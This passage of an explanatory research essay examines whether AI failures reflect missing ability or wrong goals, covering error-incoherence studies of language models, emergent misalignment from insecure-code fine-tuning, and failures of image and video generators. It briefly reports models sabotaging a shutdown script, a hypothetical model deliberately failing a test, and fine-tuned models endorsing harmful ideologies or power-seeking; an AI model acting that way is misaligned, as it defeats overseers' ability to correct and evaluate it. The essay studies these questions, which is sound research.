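Whether a model could not answer correctly or merely did not also depends on what developers want it to do. Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the one the system considers most probable, even if that probability is low. By that definition, a model answers honestly when it states a date it considers only 1% likely, as long as it considers every other date less likely. But a user who asked for a date only "if you know" would call the same reply a failure.

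## Do consistent errors reveal a wrong goal and scattered errors a lack of ability?

Another way to diagnose a model's failures is to ask it the same question many times and check whether it repeats its mistakes. A system that competently pursues the wrong goal should presumably go wrong in the same way each time, as the CoinRun agent did when it kept running to the end of the level, whereas a system that can't do the task has no obvious reason to fail in one particular way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a measurement in *The Hot Mess of AI*. It requires only repeated answers and a correct answer to compare them with, so it works without fine-tuning or a list of candidate goals.

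### Bias and variance

Statisticians split a predictor's average error into bias and variance. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high has a bias, while one whose readings jump around the true weight has variance. Hägele and colleagues apply the same split to repeated answers from one model.

For a multiple-choice question, write the correct answer y as a list with a 1 for the right option and a 0 for every other option. Write the model's answer on one attempt, f, in the same form, and let f̄ be the average of f over all attempts. Then

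average of |y − f|² = |y − f̄|² + average of |f − f̄|²

The left side is the error, and the terms on the right are the squared bias and the variance. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, with both totals taken over a set of questions:

error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error

The measure is 0 if the model gives the same wrong answer every time, and close to 1 if the model's usual answers are right and its errors are departures from them. Hägele and colleagues interpret errors dominated by bias as the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective. They call errors dominated by variance a "hot mess", meaning behaviour that serves no goal. The phrase comes from a blog post by Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a member of the team. He had some people rank animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and others rank them by coherence. Those ranked higher for intelligence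 tended to rank lower for coherence.

The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family, with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. Developers train these reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, so they are mixed cases.

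### Longer reasoning and larger models

The clearest result is that, on every kind of task, error-incoherence was higher for questions that a model reasoned about for longer. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than the median for that question had much higher error-incoherence than the shorter ones, but similar accuracy. Raising the reasoning budget that a developer can set, by contrast, slightly lowered error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

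As Qwen3 models got larger, their error-incoherence fell on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest ones, it stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. Gemma 3, another open family, behaved similarly, while Llama 3 showed no rise.

The researchers also built a toy system that learned purely by prediction. They wrote a program that walks downhill to the lowest point of a four-dimensional valley in small fixed steps, and recorded 20,000 of its walks. They then trained networks with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters to predict the program's next step from its current position, written as digits. To test each network, they had it take 2,048 steps of its own from each of 4,096 starting points and compared its endpoints with the true lowest point. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues concluded that the networks learned the correct objective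 sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

### Right eight times out of nine

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) showed in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* that error-incoherence can rise simply because a model gets better. They examined the version of error-incoherence behind the main multiple-choice results, which replaces squared distance with a logarithmic loss like the one used in pretraining. The average answer in this version is a geometric mean, calculated by multiplying each option's probabilities across all n attempts, taking the nth root, and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1.

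When each attempt is a single letter, the chosen option gets a probability of almost 1 and every other option gets δ = 10<sup>−12</sup>, which avoids taking the logarithm of zero. Each attempt that doesn't choose an option therefore multiplies that option's score by a tiny number. The most common answer has its score reduced the fewest times, so it gets nearly all of the probability in the average, even if only one more attempt chose it than the next most common answer.

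Let p<sub>g</sub> be the share of attempts that give the correct answer, p<sub>m</sub> the share that give the most common answer, and L = −log δ, which is about 27.6. Graham and colleagues derive these approximations:

error ≈ (1 − p<sub>g</sub>)L

bias² ≈ (p<sub>m</sub> − p<sub>g</sub>)L

variance ≈ (1 − p<sub>m</sub>)L

The table applies them to two models that each answer a question nine times.

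| Nine answers | p<sub>g</sub> | p<sub>m</sub> | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 8 times, wrong once | 8/9 | 8/9 | L/9 | 0 | L/9 | 1.000 |
| Right once, the same wrong answer 8 times | 1/9 | 8/9 | 8L/9 | 7L/9 | L/9 | 0.125 |

Both models give their usual answer eight times out of nine, so they are equally consistent. But when the usual answer is correct, there is no bias, and a single slip makes up the whole error. That model, which is nearly always right, scores 1.000, while a model that spreads its answers evenly over three options scores lower, at 0.940. The 1.000 is defensible as a description of the slip, which did depart from what the model normally does, but it is misleading as a description of the model.

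Going back to squared distances doesn't help, because error-incoherence on a two-option question then equals the model's accuracy. If the model answers correctly with probability p, its error is 2(1 − p), its squared bias is 2(1 − p)² and its variance is 2p(1 − p), so the variance divided by the error is p.

The same problem remains when error-incoherence is calculated over many questions. Under the approximations, the total is the number of answers that differ from the model's usual answer, divided by the number that are wrong. Suppose a weak model answers ten questions nine times each. On four of them it always gives the same wrong answer, and on each of the other six it is right seven times and wrong twice. Of its 48 wrong answers, 12 differ from its usual answer, so it scores 0.25. A stronger model is always right on four questions and wrong once on each of the other six, so it scores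 6/6, or 1. Its score is four times as high even though it departs from its usual answer half as often.

Graham and colleagues then reanalysed the original data for Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 with four other measures:

- the entropy of the answers, a standard measure of how spread out they are
- how often two attempts at the same question disagree
- how often an attempt differs from the model's most common answer
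- how often a model gets a question wrong that it usually gets right

On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four fell from the smallest model to the largest in every family, and the same was true on GPQA. Larger models were more consistent, which largely undermines the claim that they become more of a hot mess. In a revised summary, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, and call the effect of length their most robust finding.

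### Does longer reasoning scatter a model's errors?

The effect of length is harder to explain as a by-product of accuracy, because the short and long attempts at a question were about equally accurate. But *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests an explanation that would apply to any model. A short argument may plausibly support only one or two of the options, while a long one can be made to support more. If so, longer attempts would end in more varied answers.

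Reasoning can also make errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a reasoning stage, and compared each model with itself on five benchmarks. The study measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem coincide. If n attempts are wrong and n<sub>a</sub> of them give the answer a, this is

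Σ<sub>a</sub> n<sub>a</sub>(n<sub>a</sub> − 1) / n(n − 1)

The figure rose in all ten comparisons when reasoning was switched on, for example from 0.379 to 0.509 for the smaller model on a set of mathematics problems. Models make fewer errors when they reason, so the remaining errors might come from different problems. But the figure also rose in all nine comparisons that were still usable after restricting them to problems the model got wrong at least twice both with and without reasoning.

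This doesn't contradict Hägele and colleagues, because turning reasoning on is different from happening to reason for longer, and they also found that larger reasoning budgets made errors slightly more consistent. But it counts against the idea that consistent errors reveal a wrong goal. The weights were identical in both modes, and it would be strange to conclude that a model acquires a wrong goal when it is allowed to reason before answering.

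### Consistent ignorance

In the toy experiment, every network learned from a program that was heading for the right destination. The small networks still had a large bias, though they had no wrong one to learn. Hägele and colleagues describe small networks as reaching a point where they could no longer follow the correct path, and then stagnating. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objected that bias from a lack of ability is different from bias from a propensity to do something else. RobertM added that a broken model that gives the same answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent.

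Sohl-Dickstein replied that this is correct about the broken model, apologised for parts of the original blog post, and defended the paper. He was unsure what RobertM meant by propensity, since a lack of ability can cause a tendency to behave in a certain way. That is a reasonable answer for someone who only wants to predict behaviour. But a developer deciding whether to teach the system a skill or change its goal still needs to distinguish a lack of ability from a wrong goal, and bias doesn't show which one is present.

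In the software task, scattered errors are evidence of ability and consistent errors fit a lack of it, which is the opposite of the usual reading. Each unit test either passes or fails. If an agent passes a test in a share p of its runs, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p), so the share of error that comes from variance is again p. For a test that the agent passes in 27 of 30 runs, that share is 0.9. Working code seldom appears by luck, so the 27 successes show that the agent has the ability it failed to use in the other three runs. For a test that it never passes, the share is 0, which is supposed to indicate a wrong objective, but the most obvious explanation is that the agent can't solve the problem.

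Evidence from factual questions supports the same conclusion. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a consistent error as one that a model repeats in all 15 random samples and in its most likely answer. In tests of nine Qwen and Llama models on trivia and school science, scattered errors became much rarer as the models got larger, while consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly.

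Tan and colleagues suggest that such errors may come from common misconceptions in the training data, or from biases introduced by later supervised training, but they didn't test either explanation. A model trained on the same falsehood many times would repeat it without any goal of misleading people. But a larger Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where one Qwen model made a consistent error. This counts against a simple version of the misconception explanation, because misconceptions that are common on the internet should presumably affect both models, though the larger one may have learned the correct answers.

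Their probes provide more direct evidence about whether a model knows the right answer. If it did, and wrote something else to serve another goal, one might expect its activations to show that the written answer was wrong. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the science questions, a probe ranked right answers above scattered errors 92% of the time, but above consistent errors only 79% of the time. The model seems to have less information that its consistent errors are wrong, as one would expect if it believes them.

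Ensembling, in which a developer averages several answers from the same model, can make the remaining errors look like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal even though the model hasn't changed. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As theory predicts, the variance was inversely proportional to the group size and the bias stayed the same. Suppose a model's squared bias and variance are equal, so that its error-incoherence is 0.5. Averaging nine answers at a time would cut the variance to a ninth and the error-incoherence to 0.1.

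### Two sources of bias

Hägele and colleagues do divide bias further:

bias = bias<sub>mesa</sub> + bias<sub>spec</sub>

Here bias<sub>mesa</sub> is the model's average deviation from its training objective, and bias<sub>spec</sub> is the deviation of that training objective from the intended one. In CoinRun, the reward was what the designers intended, so the agent's consistent failure counts entirely as bias<sub>mesa</sub>. If the people who rated InstructGPT's answers preferred the harmful ones, its advice on shoplifting counts as bias<sub>spec</sub>.

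The division also applies to systems trained without reward. A perfect predictor would also follow buggy code with more bugs, so the bugs Codex adds to buggy code fall mostly under bias<sub>spec</sub>. Hägele and colleagues believe that their own tasks involved little misspecification. They expect variance and bias<sub>mesa</sub> to approach zero as models improve, so that bias<sub>spec</sub> accounts for most of the remaining error wherever developers have specified the objective badly.

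But bias<sub>mesa</sub> still combines goal misgeneralization, as in the agent that runs past the coin, with a consistent lack of ability, as in the small network that gets stuck on its way down the valley. The formula has no term that distinguishes the two.

### Goals that produce varied answers

A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* gave the best argument for reading bias as a wrong goal. A system with strong general abilities and a wrong objective can identify the action that best serves that objective, so its failures should repeat, as they did in CoinRun, rather than vary at random. A system that picked a new objective each time would keep undoing its own work and would not look very capable. Mere mistakes, however, may depend on chance or on unimportant details of the situation. The commenter considered the Anthropic paper's results extremely weak evidence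 about much more capable systems, but thought they pointed in a clear direction.

Another commenter replied that the best strategy is often random. Someone who always plays "rock" in rock-paper-scissors is easy to beat, so a perfect player varies their moves. Likewise, a language model that offered the same idea every time would be of little use to a writer looking for ideas.

The same thing can happen on a multiple-choice test. Suppose a model has the goal of failing a test with four options per question. If it chooses among the three wrong options at random, which might make the sabotage harder to notice, then p<sub>g</sub> is 0 and p<sub>m</sub> is 1/3, so its error-incoherence is about 0.67 by Graham and colleagues' approximations. A model that has learned a popular myth and repeats it every time scores 0, so the sabotaging model looks like more of a hot mess. Sohl-Dickstein holds that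 a deceptive system maps cleanly onto bias because it consistently achieves an outcome nobody wanted. That is true here if the researcher measures whether the model fails the test, but a researcher who records only which option it chose would miss the bias.

Answers can also vary because the question allows more than one, and Graham and colleagues identify two such causes, ambiguity and indifference. For ambiguity, they cite experiments in which models were told both to finish a series of problems and to allow themselves to be shut down. The models often sabotaged the shutdown script, but this largely stopped once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority. They had apparently resolved the conflicting instructions differently on different attempts. For indifference, Graham and colleagues cite a study in which models had to choose which country's citizens to save. When other researchers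 added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

*Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* (Bartsch, 2023) tested OpenAI models on number sequences with more than one reasonable continuation, such as 1, 2, 4, which could continue with 7 or 8. The models answered consistently 67% to 82% of the time, and more capable models were more consistent. But they usually still gave substantial probability to an alternative answer. So even a model that always gives the same answer may have computed several, and its consistency doesn't show that it was committed to one.

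*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes an experiment that would be more informative than counting repeated errors. In a long task, a model may lose track of an instruction it read much earlier, so the experiment repeats the instruction just before the decision where the model went wrong. If the model then acts correctly, it had both the ability and the willingness, and the scattered errors came from losing the information. The post predicts that repeating the instruction would fix many failures in long tasks, but nobody has yet reported trying it on Hägele and colleagues' data.

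### Fine-tuned models that contradict themselves

Consistency matters differently for models that researchers have deliberately made bad. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on examples in which requests for code were answered with insecure code, without any mention of the security flaws. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming, for example by endorsing harmful ideologies, an effect called emergent misalignment. Since the models were only trained to imitate examples, without any reward, supervised training alone seems to have given them a wrong goal.

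Graham and colleagues tested whether such models hold any goal steadily. They wrote 175 questions, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers, that were meant to exclude ambiguity and indifference. They asked each model every question 20 times. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, sorted each set of 20 answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. A model that refused every time, or said every time that the question was unclear, was counted as holding one position.

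Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged the equivalent of 1.06 equally common positions per question, where 1 means always taking the same position. GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure code averaged about 2.4. The original GPT-4.1 took the same position all 20 times it was asked to describe itself, while the fine-tuned version gave five incompatible identities. When asked about goals its developers hadn't intended, the fine-tuned version said in one answer that it sought power and in another that it wanted to make the world better.

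A model known as Wolf shows why a few striking answers can be misleading. Its training examples are individually harmless but together match Adolf Hitler's biography, and earlier work reported that it adopts his persona. It often names Hitler when asked "Who are you?", but Graham and colleagues found that it is just as likely to do so when a user asks "Who am I?" This looks more like a topic the model brings up whatever the question than a character with goals.

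Some of the contradictions could come from damaged abilities. On a standard set of school arithmetic problems, GPT-4.1 scored 94%. The insecure-code version scored 78%, and a version trained to exploit scoring rules scored 20 points below GPT-4.1. These two versions were also the most incoherent. Wolf also contradicted itself but scored 95%, so a model can be incoherent without getting worse at arithmetic.

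Even the lost points in arithmetic are hard to interpret. A model trained to give faulty code might also be giving faulty sums, or it might have learned to answer without showing its work. When the researchers added written reasoning to the insecure-code examples, the model trained on them scored 93% in arithmetic and contradicted itself less, though still far more than ordinary chat models. This result slightly favours the second explanation, but it came from a new round of training on different data.

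In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with three models and several kinds of harmful training data. They asked each fine-tuned model "Who are you?" 100 times. Most gave many different answers and often failed to name their real developer. With one exception, the models' ability to pick out their own summary from a pair fell to about chance. Tagade and colleagues conclude that this fine-tuning destabilises a model's good character rather than installing a coherent bad one.

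The two studies disagree about GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code. In Tagade and colleagues' tests, the model's answers about its identity stayed largely accurate and consistent until the researchers told it to format its reply as a Python string. The results could differ because Graham and colleagues also asked the model to describe itself, which invites longer answers with more room for contradiction, or because separate rounds of fine-tuning can turn out differently.

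Confusion about one's name is also compatible with a steady aim, since a person with amnesia can still want to get home. Tagade and colleagues cite work which found that a single "toxic persona" direction in a model's activations strongly controls emergent misalignment. One steady internal change could produce inconsistent behaviour if it raised the chance of a harmful answer on every question without determining which answers were harmful.

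The contradictions do undermine the common practice of reporting these experiments as a percentage of harmful answers. A figure of 30% could describe one character who is harmful in some situations or a model that plays a different character in each conversation. It's also unclear how far the results apply to models that acquire bad goals in other ways. When Graham and colleagues mixed an equal number of ordinary examples into the training data of two politically slanted models, consistency returned to normal, though they ran only a few such trials. They also acknowledge that chat training tends to teach a definite answer to the questions they used, which may favour ordinary chat models.

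### Systems that always give the same answer

An ordinary image classifier has no randomness when it runs. If the wolf classifier is run 30 times on the same photo of a husky in snow, it outputs "wolf" every time, so its variance is zero and all of its error is bias. The same is true of every mistake by every such classifier, including a panda mislabelled because of a quirk in one network. If bias meant a wrong goal, none of these mistakes could come from a lack of ability.

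A developer can also reduce a language model's error-incoherence to 0 without changing its weights, by keeping the prompt fixed and making the model always choose the most likely token. Hägele and colleagues ran their toy networks this way, so the variation came from the 4,096 different starting points rather than from repeated attempts at one problem.

For classifiers, the variation has to come from retraining. Statisticians originally used the method this way, training a predictor repeatedly with different data or a different random start and measuring how much its predictions changed. Suppose ten networks train on the wolf and husky photographs, and five learn the snow rule while five learn to recognise the animals. On a swapped photograph, half of the answers would be right, and with squared distances the error-incoherence would be 0.5, even though each network would follow its own rule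 consistently. The 0.5 describes how much the result of training depends on chance, not the behaviour of any single network a developer might use.

Repeated training can show whether an adversarial example exploits a quirk of one network or a cue that many networks learn from the data. Nakkiran's specially designed adversarial changes almost never carried over to a newly trained network, so nearly all of the error they caused would count as variance. Standard adversarial changes carried over about half the time.

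The consistency of errors can't show whether a network that learned the cue also learned the intended task. Kirichenko and colleagues' clothes and vehicle networks both followed the digit at the top of the picture. If retraining gave the same result each time, both networks' errors would be pure bias, even though only the clothes network had clearly learned the intended task as well.

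## Does the distinction hold for systems that generate images and video?

An image generator is supposed to produce different outputs for the same prompt, whereas if a classifier gives different answers to the same question, at least some of them are wrong. Someone who asks twice for a picture of a dog expects two different dogs. Many image and video generators are diffusion models, which learn to match the whole range of pictures in their training data, so no single picture is right or wrong by their training objective.

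### How a diffusion model learns

During training, a program adds random noise to a picture, and the network predicts the noise. Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues (2025), in *LikePhys*, give the loss as

average of |ε − ε<sub>θ</sub>(x<sub>t</sub>, t)|²

where ε is the noise, x<sub>t</sub> is the noisy picture at noise level t, and ε<sub>θ</sub> is the network's prediction. If the generator is meant to follow written prompts, the network also receives a caption. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at a time. A number called the seed fixes the starting noise, so a new seed gives a new picture. Video models do the same with all the frames of a clip.

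One noisy picture could have come from many different clean pictures. The loss is lowest when the network predicts the average noise over all of them, weighted by how likely each is. A program that removes noise using these predictions produces each kind of picture as often as it appears in the training data.

People don't generally want a generator that optimises its training objective perfectly. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024) explains that a model with perfect predictions for a finite training set could only reproduce the pictures in it. *Does Generation Require Memorization?* (2025) concludes that any creativity in these models comes from failing to optimise the objective perfectly. According to *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026), the design of a convolutional network limits what it can compute, so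 it assembles a kind of mosaic from patches of different training pictures. A generator that draws a dog nobody has photographed has therefore, strictly speaking, fallen short of its training objective. A more sensible test of its ability is how well its pictures match the wider population from which the training pictures came.

### A clock at three o'clock

A generated picture may not match its prompt because the model fails to match its training data, which is a lack of capability at the training task. The mismatch can also arise because the training data differ from what the developer wanted. In that case the objective is at fault, and a more capable model would reproduce the mismatch more faithfully.

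Suppose, with invented numbers, that a training set contains 10,000 photographs of clocks, and 9,000 of them show ten past ten, the usual pose in advertisements. Only 20 captions mention three o'clock. Twelve of those photographs show three o'clock, and the other eight show ten past ten because their captions refer to something else, such as a sale that starts at three. A user asks the model 100 times for a clock showing three o'clock, and it draws ten past ten 95 times.

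| Clocks described as "three o'clock" | Share showing ten past ten |
|---|---|
| What the user wants | 0% |
| Training photographs | 40% |
| The model's pictures | 95% |

Of the 95 points, 40 come from the data and 55 from the model's failure to match the data. A single picture of ten past ten isn't enough to tell which caused it, since a model that matched the data perfectly would still draw one in 40% of cases. If the user hadn't mentioned a time, a model that drew ten past ten in 90% of cases would have made no error.

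If no caption had mentioned three o'clock, the share in the middle row would be 0 out of 0. The training objective would then favour no particular picture, so the model could follow the prompt or default to ten past ten without doing worse in training. Goal misgeneralization requires this kind of gap in the data, whereas wrong captions are a case of misspecification.

### What current generators draw

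Image generators often fail to draw clocks showing a requested time, though some have solved this problem. Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, asked 52 image models for pictures of three clocks. When the prompt gave no time, all three clocks showed ten past ten in 67% of the pictures. Cazzaniga then asked the 20 most current models for clocks showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. All three clocks were right in 34% of pictures when the prompt gave the times in digits, in 30% when it described where each hand should point, and in 75% when it included a simple drawing of the dials. Two AI models read the clocks without knowing what the prompt had asked for.

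The averages hide very different models. In the table, a picture counts as correct only if all three clocks are right.

| Model | Dials at ten past ten, no time requested | Correct, digits | Correct, hands described | Correct, drawing attached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 2.5 Sunburst | 4 of 27 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| MAI Image 2.5 | 27 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Ideogram 4.5 | 6 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
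| Krea 2 | 21 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

MAI Image 2.5 provides the best evidence of competence at the wrong thing. When the time was given in words, it always drew the hands at ten past ten, but it could draw other times when given a drawing to copy. The drawing also made the task easier, though, because a model can copy an angle without knowing what "2:35" means. MAI Image 2.5 either lacks a way to turn words into angles or has one and doesn't use it. In a pilot test, six pictures from various models had the requested time printed on the dial while the hands showed ten past ten.

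Ideogram 4.5 failed just as completely with words, but it has no strong habit of drawing ten past ten, so its failures probably come from a missing ability rather than from that habit. Over all 20 models, 309 of the 540 dials were wrong when the prompt gave digits, and only 136 of those showed ten past ten, so the rival goal accounts for fewer than half of the errors. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) also finds the habit in only part of the output. Across many requested times, 48% of the clocks from Flux.2 and 47% of those from Gemini Nano Banana showed ten past ten.

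Cazzaniga used the models through commercial platforms, which hide the exact versions and any rewriting of the prompt. We therefore cannot tell why GPT 2.5 Sunburst succeeds, or whether training on rewards contributed.

### Abilities that an ordinary prompt doesn't bring out

Researchers who train their own small models can watch an ability develop. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models on tiny pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, 2,048 of each. They then used a set of numbers for colour and size to prompt the models for small blue circles, which were not in the training data.

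At first, the models drew something close to one of the familiar kinds. With ordinary prompts, the models in some of the five training runs drew small blue circles almost perfectly after about 8,000 steps, while those in the other runs never did. The team also tried exaggerating the colour in the prompt, for example by asking for a stronger blue than in training, and adding a "blue" component to the network's internal activations. Both methods worked in all five runs, but only from about step 6,000.

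An ordinary prompt can therefore produce a wrong image for different reasons at different points in training. Before step 6,000, the model can't make a small blue circle by any method tried. Shortly afterwards it can, but not yet from an ordinary prompt. From about the same point, earlier versions of the model could also make the circle when given the part of the finished network that processes prompts. This suggests that the model was still learning to connect prompts to concepts it had already separated. Making that connection is also an ability, so the later failures give little reason to say the model had a wrong goal.

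The gap between what a model can draw and what it draws when prompted can last a long time. A model trained on photographs of celebrities, with no women in hats among them, still tended to draw women without hats after 2 million training steps, even when asked for hats. The researchers could get it to draw the hat after about 500,000 steps by changing its activations. If such a change counts as quick tuning under Shah and colleagues' definition, this looks like goal misgeneralization, because the model can draw a woman in a hat but competently draws a woman without one instead.

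Park and colleagues also showed how incomplete captions cause such errors. They trained models on red triangles, red circles and blue circles, and deleted the word "red" from some captions of red triangles. As they deleted it from more captions, requests for a blue triangle produced a purple one, and eventually a red one. The word "triangle" had come to mean a red triangle, just as "clock" may come to mean a clock at ten past ten if captions leave out the time. When half of the red triangle captions lacked the word "red", exaggerated prompts still produced the right picture after about 1,000 training steps, but ordinary prompts failed in three of five runs even after 2,000.

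### Following the nearest ball

Physical laws provide a standard for judging video that doesn't depend on anyone's prompt. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained diffusion models from scratch on simulated videos of simple moving shapes. Each model had to generate the rest of a video from its first three frames, which were enough to reveal a ball's speed. They then compared the ball's speed in the generated video with its speed in the simulator.

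A model with 310 million parameters, trained on 3 million videos of balls moving at constant speed, had an average error of 0.012 on new balls within the range of sizes and speeds it had seen. The measuring method had an error of 0.010. Outside that range, the model's error was 0.427, and neither more data nor larger models reliably reduced it.

The models seemed to copy the most similar training example. A model trained only on balls with speeds between 2.5 and 4.0 tended to speed up slower balls. When the researchers added mirror-image videos to the training, a slow ball moving right would sometimes turn round and move left.

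The training objective does not count the model's output as an error. No training video began with a slow ball, so the share of such videos that continued slowly is 0 out of 0, as with the missing captions. "Keep the speed of the first frames" and "move like the most similar ball in training" fit the data equally well. For speed, the better explanation is that the model had not learned the first rule, rather than that it had learned the rule and ignored it. A smooth curve fitted to many examples will also be accurate between them and unreliable beyond them. The results fit that description. When the researchers left a gap in the middle of the training speeds, the model mostly got the missing speeds right if the gap was narrow and failed if it was wide.

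Another of their experiments looks more like CoinRun. The team trained a model on red balls and blue squares, then showed it blue balls and red squares. In all 1,400 tests, the model kept the colour and changed the shape to match straight after the given frames, so a blue ball became a square and a red square became a ball. A model that had merely broken down on unfamiliar objects would probably have produced something less orderly. This one had learned to use colour as a shortcut. In similar tests, it also favoured colour over size and speed, and it favoured every other attribute over shape.

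Video models handle new combinations of objects better after training on more combinations. In a more complex simulator, each scene combined four of eight kinds of object. People judged 67% of the model's videos of unfamiliar combinations physically abnormal when it had trained on 6 combinations, and 10% when it had trained on 60. The larger training set also contained ten times as many videos, so part of the improvement may come from the amount of data.

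Video diffusion models don't always copy the nearest training example. *ViDecide* (2026) trained models to solve puzzles by generating a video of the solution, then tested them on puzzles larger than any in training. Models that generated all the frames together solved almost none. Those that generated one frame after another solved 32% to 51%, and a further round of training raised this to between 38% and 74%. Kang and colleagues used models that process all the frames together, which may partly explain why those models failed. But puzzles have discrete moves, so the result may not apply to continuous quantities such as speed.

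### Do large video models know more physics than they show?

A coherent video is weak evidence that its generator can depict physics correctly. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) measured quantities such as positions and angles in videos from eight generators on 40 tasks, and found a gap between the videos' coherence and their performance on the physical tests.

Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2025), in *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*, tested falling balls with generators including Veo3, Wan and Cosmos. In videos from the 5-billion-parameter version of Wan, balls fell with an average acceleration of 1.81 m/s², close to gravity on the Moon. On Earth it is 9.81. Perhaps the models were competently imitating slow-motion footage. The researchers' second test, designed to rule out errors of scale and frame rate, bears on this too. A ball dropped from height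 h takes t = √(2h/g) to land, so for two balls

t<sub>1</sub>² / t<sub>2</sub>² = h<sub>1</sub> / h<sub>2</sub>

A ball dropped from four metres takes twice as long to land as one dropped from one metre, whatever the strength of gravity or the playback speed. In most of the models' videos, the higher ball landed too late relative to the lower one, so skilful imitation of slow motion can't be the whole explanation.

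Yuan and colleagues used the training loss as a test. They made pairs of simulated videos that looked alike except that one broke a physical law, added the same noise to both, and checked which gave the lower loss. A model that matched real footage should give the possible video the lower loss, since real footage contains no impossible events. Even the best of the 12 models tested failed to do this in 43.6% of comparisons, compared with 50% for random guessing. These are capability failures because the models failed to match their training data, though simulated videos are somewhat unlike real footage.

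Yet some of the same models contain more information about physics than this suggests. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) ran the generating process backwards, from a finished video towards noise, and trained probes on the network's activations along the way. Probes on a small version of Wan, which had done little better than chance in the loss test, could distinguish possible from impossible videos 81% of the time, though on different test sets. Probes on the network's compressed video inputs did no better than chance, so the network must compute this information itself. On the parabola videos designed by Kang's team, the researchers could also read off a ball's starting position and speed.

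The network may not use the information the probes find. The layers that were easiest to read were not the ones that reduced the videos' plausibility most when disrupted. Information that doesn't reach the output is not evidence of a rival goal, as with the bus manufacturer that Gemma could recognise but not name.

### Which explanation fits, and what would decide?

The clock that returns to ten past ten and the slow ball that speeds up suggest different predictions about what a model does with an unusual request. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *PhysWeep*, set these against each other. If θ is the requested value of some physical quantity, such as gravity, and θ̂ is the value measured in the video, then

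falling back on a default: θ̂ = αθ + (1 − α)θ<sub>0</sub>

copying the nearest familiar case: θ̂ = min(θ, θ<sub>edge</sub>)

where θ<sub>0</sub> is the default, α is the weight given to the request, and θ<sub>edge</sub> is the highest familiar value. The researchers requested many values from three open generators, using several seeds for each. Neither formula fitted. With one seed, CogVideoX made objects fall at about 11.4 m/s² for every request between 5 and 15, and with another at about 7.1. The measurements were reliable, since the same method recovered the right values from simulated videos.

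It would be odd to say that a model's goal changes with its random seed, even though each video on its own looks like the confident pursuit of a wrong value. A simpler explanation is that the model has learned how falling objects tend to look but not how to connect the words in the prompt to the motion, and that the seed picks one kind of fall. The evidence is limited to older models and plain artificial scenes. In ten of the 18 combinations of model and physical quantity, no video within the familiar range showed motion clear enough to measure, and the seed had a clear effect in only five of the eight that the researchers could analyse fully.

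Competence at the wrong thing therefore explains the missing hats, the blue ball that becomes a square and perhaps MAI Image 2.5's clocks. In most of the physical failures, the models do not do any single wrong thing well, so a better description is that they have not learned the rule.

The researchers could check this verdict by briefly fine-tuning a model on one case and testing it on others. For example, they could take the model that had seen only speeds between 2.5 and 4.0, tune it on a few balls moving at 2.0, and then show it a ball moving at 1.0. If the ball keeps its speed, the model probably already had most of what it needed to apply the rule. If the ball speeds up to 2.0, the tuning has only added another example to copy. They could likewise tune a clock model on a few times of day and test it on different ones.

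Thozhiyoor and colleagues came close to this experiment. They tuned Wan on 100 clips of single balls falling under Earth's gravity, which raised the average acceleration in its videos from 1.81 to 6.43 m/s². More detailed prompts had made no significant difference. The improvement carried over to pairs of balls and to objects on slopes, neither of which appeared in the clips, so Wan may already have learned more of the rule than its earlier videos showed. But accelerations still ranged from 1.24 to 16.64 m/s². To find out how much of the gain came from abilities Wan already had, researchers would have to tune a comparable model on the same 100 clips, one whose earlier training data contained no falling objects.

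## Does it matter which kind of failure it is when the system does not act?

It takes extra training runs and a comparison model to find out whether a video generator lacks a rule or has learned it but doesn't apply it. Researchers who study agents have three reasons to distinguish failures of capability from failures of objective. A capable system with the wrong goal can do more harm than an inept one, more capability can increase that harm, and the two failures need different remedies. These reasons don't all apply equally well to systems that produce only labels, text or pictures.

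### How much harm a wrong label can do

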